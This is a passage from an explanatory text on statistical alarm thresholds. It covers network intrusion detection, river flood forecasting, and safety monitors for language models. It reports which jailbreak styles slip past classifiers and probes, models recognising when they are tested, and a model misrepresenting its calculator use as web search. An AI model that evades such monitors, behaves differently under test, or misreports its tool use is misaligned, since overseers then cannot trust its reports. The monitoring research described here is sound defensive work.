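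Suppose the score is the share of packets in a short time window that ask to open a new connection. The base threshold is 0.10, the fit gives σ = 0.02 and ξ = 0, and the operator has chosen q = one in 10,000. The alarm threshold is then 0.10 + 0.02 × ln(200), or about 0.21. SPOT treats each new value in one of three ways:

- If the value is above 0.21, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the value out of its model.
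- If it is between 0.10 and 0.21, SPOT adds the excess to its list, fits the tail again and recalculates the alarm threshold.
- If it is 0.10 or less, SPOT only adds one to its count of values.

The algorithm stores only the excesses, about 2% of the stream, and on an ordinary laptop it processed more than 1,000 values a second.

Leaving alarms out of the model stops an attack from stretching the fitted tail and raising the threshold. But some alarms are harmless, and leaving them out removes the highest harmless values from the data used to fit the tail. With q = 0.001, about one excess in twenty is missing, which tends to lower the threshold. SPOT also can't learn a new kind of harmless traffic that scores above the threshold, so if a company starts a nightly backup that does, it will set off alarms every night.

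The first threshold is imprecise because 20 excesses give ξ a standard error of about 0.22. In the example, the 95% interval for ξ corresponds to alarm thresholds from 0.14 to 0.52. The estimate improves as excesses accumulate, if the traffic stays the same.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT's threshold on independent values from a standard normal distribution, with q = 0.001, for which the correct threshold is 3.09. They ran SPOT 100 times on 15,000 values for each of five initial batch sizes, from 300 to 5,000. The average error was low, shrank as more values arrived, and settled at the same level for every batch size. This was an easy test, since about 15 of the 15,000 values should exceed the correct threshold, so by the end SPOT hardly had to extrapolate. Small threshold errors also cause larger errors in the false-alarm rate. For example, a threshold 5% below 3.09 would raise the rate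 from 0.10% to about 0.17%.

### Following a baseline that moves

SPOT is designed for values whose distribution never changes, but network traffic rises in the morning and falls at night. A variant called DSPOT subtracts from each value the average of the last d values that raised no alarm, then applies SPOT to the difference. If the threshold for the difference is 80, the alarm sounds at 380 packets a second when the recent average is 300, and at 580 when the average rises to 500.

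Siffer and colleagues tried DSPOT on the share price of the French electricity company EDF, and it flagged the drop that followed an explosion at one of the company's nuclear plants in February 2017. They also ran a longer test on magnetic-field readings from a satellite. For the first 8,000 minutes the peaks tended to be above the recent average, and afterwards they tended to be below it. The upper threshold stayed high after the change because DSPOT keeps every excess it has recorded. To address this weakness, they suggest keeping only the last k excesses. A small k makes the threshold follow changes faster but makes the estimate of ξ less certain.

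DSPOT corrects only for changes in the average. If traffic becomes twice as variable around the same average, the differences from the average double and false alarms multiply until the tail model adjusts. McNeil and Frey's method for trading losses avoids this by dividing each difference from the average by the current volatility. DSPOT also leaves values that raise alarms out of its moving average, so if traffic jumps above the threshold and stays there, the alarm never stops. A gradual increase raises the moving average too and may not trigger an alarm, which an attacker could exploit.

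### Why a setting of 0.01% gave nearly 4% false positives

The main test used internet traffic from the MAWI archive, which holds a 15-minute recording for each day. Attackers often scan a network for a way in by sending many SYN packets, which ask to open a connection. Siffer and colleagues computed the share of SYN packets in successive 50-millisecond windows. They set up SPOT on the last 1,000 windows from 17 August 2012 and ran it on the next day's recording with q = one in 10,000. A separate project, MAWILab, had labelled the attacks. SPOT found 86% of the malicious flows (groups of related packets, such as those of one connection), with a false-positive rate just under 4%.

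The false-positive rate is up to 400 times q, but the two measure different things. The setting q is the probability that a window of ordinary traffic triggers the alarm, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless flows that were in a flagged window. Siffer and colleagues counted every flow in a flagged window as flagged, so a harmless flow counts as a false positive if it shares a 50-millisecond window with a scan that correctly triggers the alarm.

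A 15-minute recording has 18,000 windows, so setting q to one in 10,000 allows about two false alarms. If the windows with real attacks contained nearly 4% of the harmless flows, SPOT would have produced the reported result while working as designed. Siffer and colleagues varied q by a factor of 750, from about 8 in a million to 6 in 1,000, and the false-positive rate stayed below about 4.5%, which supports this explanation. But they do not report how many windows SPOT flagged wrongly, so a poor tail fit or a difference between the two days could explain some of the gap between q and the false-positive rate.

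Which of the two rates matters depends on how the operator responds to alarms. Two false alarms in 15 minutes is manageable if staff review the flagged windows, but a system that automatically blocks every flow in a flagged window would block nearly one harmless flow in 25.

### The same false-alarm setting with different detection rates

The 86% detection rate depends on scans containing an unusually high share of SYN packets. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password sends hardly any, so this score would not reveal them at any choice of q. A very small q can make detection impossible for any attack. The SYN share cannot exceed 1, but a fitted tail with ξ at or above zero has no upper limit, so the threshold may be above 1.

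*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a different monitor. Asadi fitted a mixture of normal distributions to harmless data, used the improbability of each case under this model as its alarm score, and set thresholds with the peaks-over-threshold method. The table shows the results for a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, averaged over five random splits of each dataset.

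| Data | Number of features | False-alarm rate achieved | Anomalies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 3 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Mail traffic | 3 | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography | 6 | 0.16% | 20% |
| Space shuttle | 9 | 0.09% | 96% |
| Handwriting (Pendigits) | 16 | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.38% | 51% |
| Handwriting (Optdigits) | 64 | 1.21% | 1% |

In the first five rows, the false-alarm rate was at most 1.6 times the target, but detection ranged from 1% to 100%. In the last row, the false-alarm rate was twelve times the target. Asadi attributes this to the difficulty of modelling data with many features. Asadi probably made it worse by calibrating the thresholds on the same harmless cases used to fit the mixture. A model with many parameters gives its training data lower scores than new data, so a threshold fitted to the training scores is too low. An operator should calibrate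 on harmless cases that the monitor has never processed. Asadi also tested only rates of 1% and 0.1%, which are high enough to estimate by counting, without a tail fit.

Controlling misses by the same method requires fitting the tail of the failures' scores. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) does this, using peaks over threshold to limit a classifier's false negatives. It needs a sample of the cases the classifier must not miss, which an operator worried about an unprecedented failure doesn't have.

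### Dependence, several peaks and heavy tails

SPOT assumes that values are independent and that their distribution has a single peak. Neighbouring 50-millisecond windows are not independent, because a large download or a scan spans many windows. False alarms therefore cluster, and the fit is less certain than it looks, as with trading losses. Siffer and colleagues left dependent data for later work.

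A second peak in the scores can spoil the fit. Suppose a backup ran during 1% of the initial windows and produced scores around 0.8, while the other scores stayed below 0.2. The base threshold would fall among the lower scores, and the excesses would form two widely separated groups, which no generalized Pareto distribution can match. An abnormal score of 0.5, in the gap between the groups, might not trigger the alarm, because SPOT flags only values that are too high.

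The independent evidence on heavy tails is mixed. Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet (2021), in *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series*, compared the share of values beyond each fitted quantile with the expected share. On a sine wave with heavy-tailed noise, the average error was 0.90 percentage points for SPOT and 0.57 for DSPOT. On a real series, the number of Twitter posts mentioning a company's shares in each five-minute interval, it was 0.96 for SPOT and 1.08 for DSPOT, so subtracting the moving average made the estimate slightly worse. An error of one percentage point is serious when the target false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Ehrlich and colleagues were promoting their own method, a neural network that adjusts the tails over time, which had an error of 0.42 on the real series. They used 5% of the data for each tail instead of SPOT's 2%.

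SPOT's fixed base threshold, the 98% quantile, is convenient, but the algorithm never checks whether the tail model fits above it. Zhou found that the base threshold can matter for language-model toxicity scores. As it moved from the 70% to the 98.5% quantile, the estimates of ξ had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19 for each of four models. With another score, based on how improbable each text was under a second model, a standard test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution at every base threshold tried. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) includes a rule that software could apply at each refit, which is to use the lowest base threshold whose estimate of ξ is inside the 95% intervals for all higher ones.

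### Later versions of the method

Siffer, Termier and colleagues, who developed SPOT, used it to build an intrusion detector. *Netspot* (2020) describes the detector as one module of a wider monitoring system, not a complete defence. SPOT's underlying method, peaks over threshold, has also spread well beyond intrusion detection. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists it among the most common ways to set alarm thresholds for neural networks. The main alternative the paper describes, trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best results, needs labelled anomalies and so cannot be used before deployment. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) applies peaks over threshold to mobile networks, where a flood of connection messages can overload the system, and recalculates the threshold at every time step.

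Some newer versions of SPOT weaken the link between q and the false-alarm rate. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's threshold by a factor. The factor may improve results on a given dataset, but unless it equals 1, q is no longer the intended probability of a false alarm.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the tail separately in each time window and requires at least 30 excesses, more than SPOT's initial batch usually provides. It also moves the threshold only 5% of the way towards each new estimate and caps the change at 5% per window, so one bad fit does little harm. But if the correct threshold doubles, the alarm threshold needs about 14 windows to cover half the distance. The method also extrapolates very little, because its target false-alarm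 rate is 1% and its base threshold is the 98% quantile, which 2% of values already exceed. Simply counting values would estimate the 1% threshold nearly as well.

### An operating point or a guarantee

Siffer and colleagues conclude that their method can provide thresholds with "strong statistical guarantees". Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) disagree in a position paper, *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*. Their paper covers machines such as cars and robots, whose software needs an alarm for conditions that its models do not cover. They write that a threshold from a tail fit is "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

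Spotorno and colleagues ask for a series of checks because the excess theorem describes a limit, while an operator has a finite sample, an estimated shape and a chosen base threshold. The formula returns an alarm threshold for any q, whether or not the data justify it. They recommend that the analyst compare several base thresholds with stability and mean-excess plots, carry the uncertainty in σ and ξ through to the alarm threshold, and thin out or model clustered excesses. Tests of fit must also account for the parameters having been estimated from the same data, which the simplest version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not do.

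The analyst should then run the chosen threshold once on recordings not used in calibration, and report the false-alarm rate with an uncertainty interval. Spotorno and colleagues recommend repeating this test under different operating conditions and realistic changes. If the fit is unstable or the conditions have changed, the operator should recalibrate or switch to a cautious fallback. They propose these checks without having tried them on a real system, but each addresses a known source of error.

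The test on new recordings is the most important check, and it limits how much data a tail fit can save. For a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the 3/n rule requires 30,000 clean windows. That is only 25 minutes of network traffic, although dependence between windows would lengthen this and someone would have to confirm that the traffic was harmless. That much data would nearly be enough to set the threshold by counting alone. On a network, a tail fit is therefore mainly useful for setting a threshold soon after a change, before enough new data have arrived. The company has far too few replies to check a rate of one in a million this way, so its threshold remains an operating point.

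### Thresholds on language-model traffic

AI developers also automatically screen traffic for requests that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published accounts of how they set the thresholds, and neither used a tail fit.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers calibrated the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The resulting threshold is an empirical quantile, and at this rate there is little need to extrapolate.

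The calibration data did not match real use exactly. Two systems calibrated in this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both rates were below the intended limit of 0.1%, so the thresholds were higher than necessary and the classifiers may have missed attacks that they could have caught within that limit. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily have been 0.2 or 0.6 percentage points.

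Cunningham and colleagues used a different rule for one threshold, choosing it by how many known attacks it would miss. In their two-stage system, a classifier that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in internal tests, and this sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They could do this because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time. The threshold protects against attacks that resemble the ones they had collected.

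Paid testers looked for jailbreaks to measure protection against new attacks. Of the two systems calibrated to the same 0.1%, the older had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts and the newer had 2 in 226,000. The newer system's rate is about half as high, though two cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

Google DeepMind's method resembles van Dantzig's calculation for dikes in that it assigns a weight to each kind of error. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. A threshold that added one percentage point of false alarms was therefore better only if it removed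 more than ten points of misses. A third weight, of 2, covered false alarms on harmless security questions, but the data used to choose the threshold contained no such questions.

This method uses recorded attacks as well as harmless prompts, so it can balance false alarms against missed attacks, but only for attacks like those recorded. On test data, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At the same threshold, it missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

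## River flow at Bern and conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction can give an operator the guarantee that a tail fit lacks, and the guarantee holds for samples of any size. It sets a threshold from the ranks of the recorded scores, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution, but it can't set a finite threshold above the highest recorded score. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, extended the method with a generalized Pareto tail and tested it on the river Aare, which has flooded the Swiss capital, Bern, several times.

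### A threshold from ranks

Take n calibration scores and one new score, and suppose that all n + 1 are exchangeable and no two are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest. It is above the j-th highest calibration score exactly when it is among the j highest of all n + 1 scores, so

P(new score > j-th highest calibration score) = j/(n + 1)

The user chooses a miss level α, the largest acceptable probability that a new score exceeds the threshold. The threshold is the j-th highest calibration score, where j is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 calibration scores and α = 1%, it is the tenth highest. For the company, which calibrates on harmless replies, α is the maximum acceptable false-alarm rate. For a river forecaster, it is the maximum acceptable chance that the water rises above the forecast limit.

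Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing this method in the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes its simplest version, split conformal prediction. The analyst uses half of the data to fit a model and the other to compute calibration scores, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. The guarantee holds even if the model is terrible. A bad model only makes the threshold less useful, for instance by setting a flood limit so high that the city learns nothing from it.

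### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 1% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and its threshold may be too high or too low. To find out by how much, replace each score with the share of the whole population that scores above it. For independent, continuous scores, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true miss level of the threshold is the j-th smallest of n such numbers, which has a beta distribution:

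true miss level ~ Beta(j, n + 1 − j)

The true miss level of a conformal threshold set at the jth highest of n calibration scores varies with the calibration set. Its mean is j/(n + 1), the guaranteed value. For the tenth highest of 999 scores, the mean is 1%, but the middle 95% of calibration sets give true miss levels from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows how operators can get a guarantee for their particular calibration set. If the threshold is the jth highest of n scores, the true miss level exceeds 1% when fewer than j of those scores come from the top 1% of the population. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this happening. With 999 scores, it is about 46% for the tenth highest score and about 3% for the fifth highest, so an operator who wants 95% confidence has to use the fifth highest and accept a higher threshold.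 *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the beta distribution as a benchmark and measures how far the true coverage departs from it when the scores are not independent draws from one distribution.

### Why rare levels need so many scores

The highest finite threshold available from ranks is the largest of the n calibration scores, which a new score exceeds with probability 1/(n + 1). If α is smaller than that, no calibration score is high enough, and the method returns an infinite threshold. The alarm then never sounds, so it satisfies any limit on false alarms but detects no failures.

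The threshold is therefore finite only if n ≥ 1/α − 1. A miss level of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 calibration scores, so the company's 10,000 are just enough, but a miss level of one in a million requires 999,999.

A cleverer formula, such as doubling the largest score, cannot avoid this. Take any rule that turns n scores into a finite threshold, and suppose that a fraction p of all scores lie far above any threshold the rule is likely to produce from the rest. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the calibration set contains none of these high scores, and the next score then exceeds the threshold with probability at least about p. The miss level is therefore at least about p(1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches its maximum of about 0.37/(n + 1) when p = 1/(n + 1).

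For the company's 10,000 scores, that is about one in 27,000. No finite threshold computed from those scores alone can guarantee a rate of one in a million for every possible distribution.

### Adding a generalized Pareto tail

Pasche and colleagues start with a model that forecasts a limit that tomorrow's flow should exceed with probability α. The score is the actual flow minus this limit, so it is positive when the flow exceeds the limit. Calibration produces a correction, which the forecaster adds to every future limit. In ordinary conformal prediction, the correction is one of the ranked scores. In the extreme version, the forecaster fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest 5% of the scores and takes the correction from the fitted tail.

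Since the best-fitting quantile can easily be too low, Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval for a high quantile. Let q be the level that a new score exceeds with probability α₁, and let α₂ be the probability that the interval fails to contain q. The upper end of the interval works as a threshold if

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α

To prove this, we write U for the upper end. If a new score is at most q and U is at least q, then the score is at most U. The first event has probability at least 1 − α₁, and the second has probability at least 1 − α₂. Since the new score is independent of the calibration set, both happen with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

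The natural choice is to make α₁ and α₂ equal, each about half of α. For a miss level of one in 10,000, the forecaster estimates the one-in-20,000 level and uses an interval that should be wrong for one calibration set in 20,000. The 95% interval usually used for flood levels is wrong for one in 20 calibration sets.

Requiring so much confidence pushes the threshold far above the best estimate. Suppose the company's 200 excesses follow the exponential curve closely, with σ = 1. For a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the method with a profile likelihood interval puts the threshold about 20 above u, compared with 5.3 for the best estimate. For a rate of one in a million, it puts the threshold about 400 above u instead of 9.9. That threshold is finite, but a monitor using it would miss any failure that scores less than about 400 above u.

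### How the intervals performed in simulations

Pasche and colleagues simulated data whose true quantiles they knew, with either normal noise or heavy-tailed noise with a tail index between about 3 and 10. They used calibration sets of 1,000, about 3,160 and 10,000 scores, and five miss levels from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. They ran each combination 100 times. The table summarises the results for heavy-tailed noise when the forecasts were exactly right.

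| Source of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranks alone | infinite in most settings |
| Best estimate from the tail fit | too low with small samples and rare levels |
| Delta-method interval | slightly too low at the rarest levels, and unstable with small samples |
| Bootstrap interval | slightly too low at the rarest levels, but always finite |
| Profile likelihood interval | reached the target in every setting, but sometimes gave no answer |

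In the hardest setting, with 1,000 scores and a miss level of one in 100,000, the software failed to find the upper end of the profile likelihood interval in 85% of runs. It had to estimate a one-in-200,000 level with 99.9995% confidence from 50 excesses. The likelihood curve becomes almost flat in this setting, so the software can't find where it crosses the cutoff. The failure rate fell to 2% or less with 3,160 scores and to zero with 10,000.

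Moving the base threshold slightly often produced an answer, and Pasche and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when it does not. The advice is practical, but the proof does not cover repeatedly changing the base threshold until the program works. Good coverage in the hardest setting also means little if only about 15 runs in 100 gave an answer at the first attempt.

Replacing the exact forecasts with those of a neural network trained on 5,000 observations made little difference. The profile likelihood threshold was slightly too low in only one setting, the rarest miss level with the largest calibration set. More data probably made the result worse because it narrowed the interval without reducing the systematic error from fitting the top 5%, so the interval no longer covered that error. When Pasche and colleagues used a deliberately poor linear model, average coverage still reached the target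 in every setting. With normal noise, all three kinds of interval were higher than necessary.

### The test on the Aare

The models forecast the river's average flow for the next day from rainfall at six weather stations and flow at an upstream gauge over the previous ten days. Pasche and colleagues trained them on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated them on the next ten years, and tested them on the 38 years up to 1999. At the 99.99% level, they expected the flow to exceed the limit on 1.4 days in those 38 years.

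The Aare carries far more water in early summer than in winter, so a January score and a July score are not exchangeable. Pasche and colleagues therefore divided the year into 24 blocks and computed a separate correction for each. They gave calibration days from the same block a weight of 2, days three months away a weight of 1, and days six months away a weight of 0. They also used these weights in the likelihood when fitting the tail.

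The test used five forecasting models, one of which ignored the weather and always gave the same limit. Without correction, most limits were too low. Ordinary conformal calibration helped at moderate levels such as 80%, made coverage worse at somewhat higher levels, and gave infinite limits at the two highest. With the extreme version, the flow exceeded the limit less often than the target allowed, for every model at every level. At 99.99%, the flow exceeded the limit on at most one day in 38 years. On 25 July 1973, for example, it passed the neural network's uncorrected limit but stayed below the corrected one.

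The limits were also low enough to be useful. At 99.9%, they were not much higher than those from ordinary conformal calibration, and in some seasons they were lower.

At the rarest level, the count of exceedances provides limited evidence. If days are independent, a limit that the river passes ten times too often would have about 14 exceedances in the test, so seeing one or none rules it out. A limit that the river passes three times too often would still have one or none about 8% of the time. The results also depended on a few floods. When Pasche and colleagues varied the calibration period from 3 to 15 years, coverage at some levels fell as the period grew. They think this is because the largest flows happened to come in years 1, 3 and 15.

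### The years after 1999

Pasche and colleagues left out all data after 1999 because the distribution had changed. *Hochwasserwahrscheinlichkeiten (Jahreshochwasser)*, flood statistics from the Swiss environment office (BAFU), lists the highest annual peaks at Bern from 1918 to 2020. The top five were all in 1999 or later, and the two largest were 613 cubic metres per second in May 1999 and 605 in August 2005. BAFU's *Aare* page for the same gauge lists another peak of 562 in July 2021.

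By the ranking argument, if the 103 annual peaks were exchangeable, the probability that the five highest would all fall in the last 22 years would be about one in 3,300. This somewhat overstates the evidence against exchangeability, because the 22 years begin with the largest flood, but exchangeability still looks doubtful. The office's current estimate of the 100-year flood is 549 cubic metres per second, with a 95% interval from 495 to 604, and the river's flow has exceeded the top of that interval twice since 1999.

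According to *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022), an earlier paper by Pasche and Engelke, the environment office found a significant break in the 1990s but no clear cause. Flooding in the region may simply rise and fall over several decades.

That paper also gives a reason to think daily forecasts might stay reliable after such a break. A model that uses recent rain and flow will raise its limits when there is more rain, even if the cause is unknown. This works if the weather has changed but the river still responds to rain as before. The years after 1999 would have been a good test of whether this holds for the new method. Leaving them out was reasonable for checking how the method works under stable conditions, but a forecaster in 1998 would still have had to forecast 1999.

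### A finite threshold without the original guarantee

Ordinary conformal prediction needs only exchangeability. The extreme version also needs the confidence interval to contain the true value as often as claimed, which depends on the tail fit. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the finite-sample guarantee and argue that any method that extrapolates must do so. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the remaining guarantee as coverage in the limit of large samples, under certain assumptions.

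The wide interval protects against random error in σ and ξ, but not against a class of inputs missing from the calibration set, such as the special scores in the proof above. An operator also cannot confirm that the interval is wrong for only one calibration set in 20,000, because that would take tens of thousands of calibration sets. By the standard of Spotorno and colleagues, the result is still an operating point, though a more cautious one than the best-fitting quantile.

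The approach has done less well in forecasting recessions. *Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026) forecast them up to six months ahead with a target of 90% coverage, and coverage at long horizons still fell short with extreme-value methods. Across 200 random calibration sets, the width of the score range explained up to 85% of the variation in coverage, while the number of recessions in the set explained only 2%. Choosing the calibration set for diversity raised six-month coverage from 67.8% to 81.4%.

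This finding is partly almost automatic, since a set with higher scores gives a higher threshold, and a set chosen this way is no longer exchangeable with future data. Economic data aren't exchangeable to begin with, because each month resembles the one before. The finding is still useful for the company, since ten thousand replies to similar questions would probably calibrate an alarm worse than ten thousand from a wide range of customers and tasks.

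### Conformal risk control

A threshold on one score treats every error alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalized the method to losses of different sizes. Each case has a loss L(λ), where λ is a setting such as a threshold. The loss must have a known maximum B, and it must never grow when λ becomes stricter. The operator chooses the least strict λ for which

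(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B accounts for the next case by assuming it has the worst possible loss. The average loss over all n + 1 cases is then at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. If the loss is 1 when a score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp that the system missed, and over 1,000 random splits of the data it missed 9.87% on average.

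The original formula can fail badly if the loss can grow as the setting becomes stricter. One such loss is the share of alarms that are false, which may rise or fall when the operator raises the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides guarantees for such losses.

The sample-size limit remains, because the left-hand side is B/(n + 1) even if every recorded loss is zero. For B = 1, a target of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 cases.

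*CORA* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that operate a phone. A monitor gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries it out only if the score is at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action. With 999 labelled actions and a target of 1%, the operator can raise the threshold as long as it would let through no more than nine harmful ones.

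When the failure has never happened, this guarantee can hold even if the monitor blocks nothing. Suppose an operator has 9,999 labelled actions, none of them harmful, and a target of one in 10,000. Every threshold then satisfies the formula, so the operator would choose the highest one, which lets every action through. The guarantee still holds because exchangeability implies that harmful actions are rare enough on average. But it only limits how often harm occurs among all actions. It doesn't limit the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through.

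### Results on language models

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used conformal thresholds to limit false alarms from classifiers that screen emails. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails missed roughly doubled, from 6.2% to 12.5%. The language models' scores took only 10 or 11 different values, so an operator had few thresholds to choose from. The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, but ties can make the threshold higher than the target requires.

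A model that makes too many errors can fail to meet even a moderate target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text, and let them decline to answer when their confidence was low. Suppose a model makes 24 errors in 100 answers and the target is 10%. Even with a perfect confidence score, which removes only wrong answers, the model must decline 15.6% of the time to reach the target. In general, a model with an error rate μ above the target α must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the time.

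For error-rate targets stricter than 20%, Kotte certified only 51 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target with the simplest statistical bound. A bound that accounted for variance certified 72. The best method certified 80. It used a gambler's growing capital as evidence, much like the test that de Vilmarest and Wintenberger used for base thresholds. These targets are thousands of times less strict than one in a million, and most of the certificates would not hold on new data, since the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

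In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) limited the average toxicity of the worst replies, the same measure as expected shortfall in banking. They generated 40 replies to each of 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and chose the threshold on 60% of the prompts. On the other 4,000, the method kept average toxicity below the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. The worst 10% is still 400 cases, so the experiment did not test rare events. The "human" toxicity ratings also came from the Detoxify classifier, and the machine ratings from a version of it that Chen and colleagues had retrained on biased data.

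Labels are a more serious problem in *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), which computes an upper bound on the risk that a language model's output is unsafe. If the measured risk is zero in all n calibration cases, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, the same as for a trial with no failures. But the measured risk is one minus the probability of "safe" assigned by a guardrail model, which is a classifier for harmful text. A harmful output that the guardrail confidently rates as safe therefore adds almost nothing to the bound, however many calibration cases there are.

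## Measuring rare language-model failures by replay and guided sampling

An AI developer can run a model millions of times before releasing it, whereas a river forecaster has to wait for the next flood. The developer can therefore measure many failures that a small trial would miss, without extrapolating from the tail of a distribution. The simplest method is to replay real conversations with the new model. For rarer failures, the developer can steer the sampling towards them and then correct the estimated failure rate for this steering.

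### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use and cuts off each conversation after that message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, OpenAI grades a sample of its real replies in the same way and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

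The test covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool or writing forbidden sexual content. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the real rates.

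*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares replay with two simpler forecasts. The first uses OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the existing tests in 7. The second forecast assumes that the previous model's rates will not change, and it was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay did better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, replay did better in 8.

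The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any systematic difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay software. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used for real traffic, and have since corrected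 it. Replaying more conversations would not have removed these differences, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. A clean test record is then weak evidence of later behaviour, and test scores are not exchangeable with scores from real use. Replay reduces this problem because real users wrote the messages, so the conversations lack the usual signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name.

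Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These appeared in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 rarely recognises replayed conversations as tests. A more capable model might notice differences between real and replayed conversations that GPT-5.2 missed, or notice them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

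Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions side by side mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitating model was given the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access.

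Outsiders can't use a developer's private conversations, but public ones work to some extent. Anthropic used the public collection WildChat to calibrate its classifiers. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. The company with the customer-file assistant has an advantage because it can replay its own trial conversations whenever it changes models.

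### The rarest failures that replay can measure

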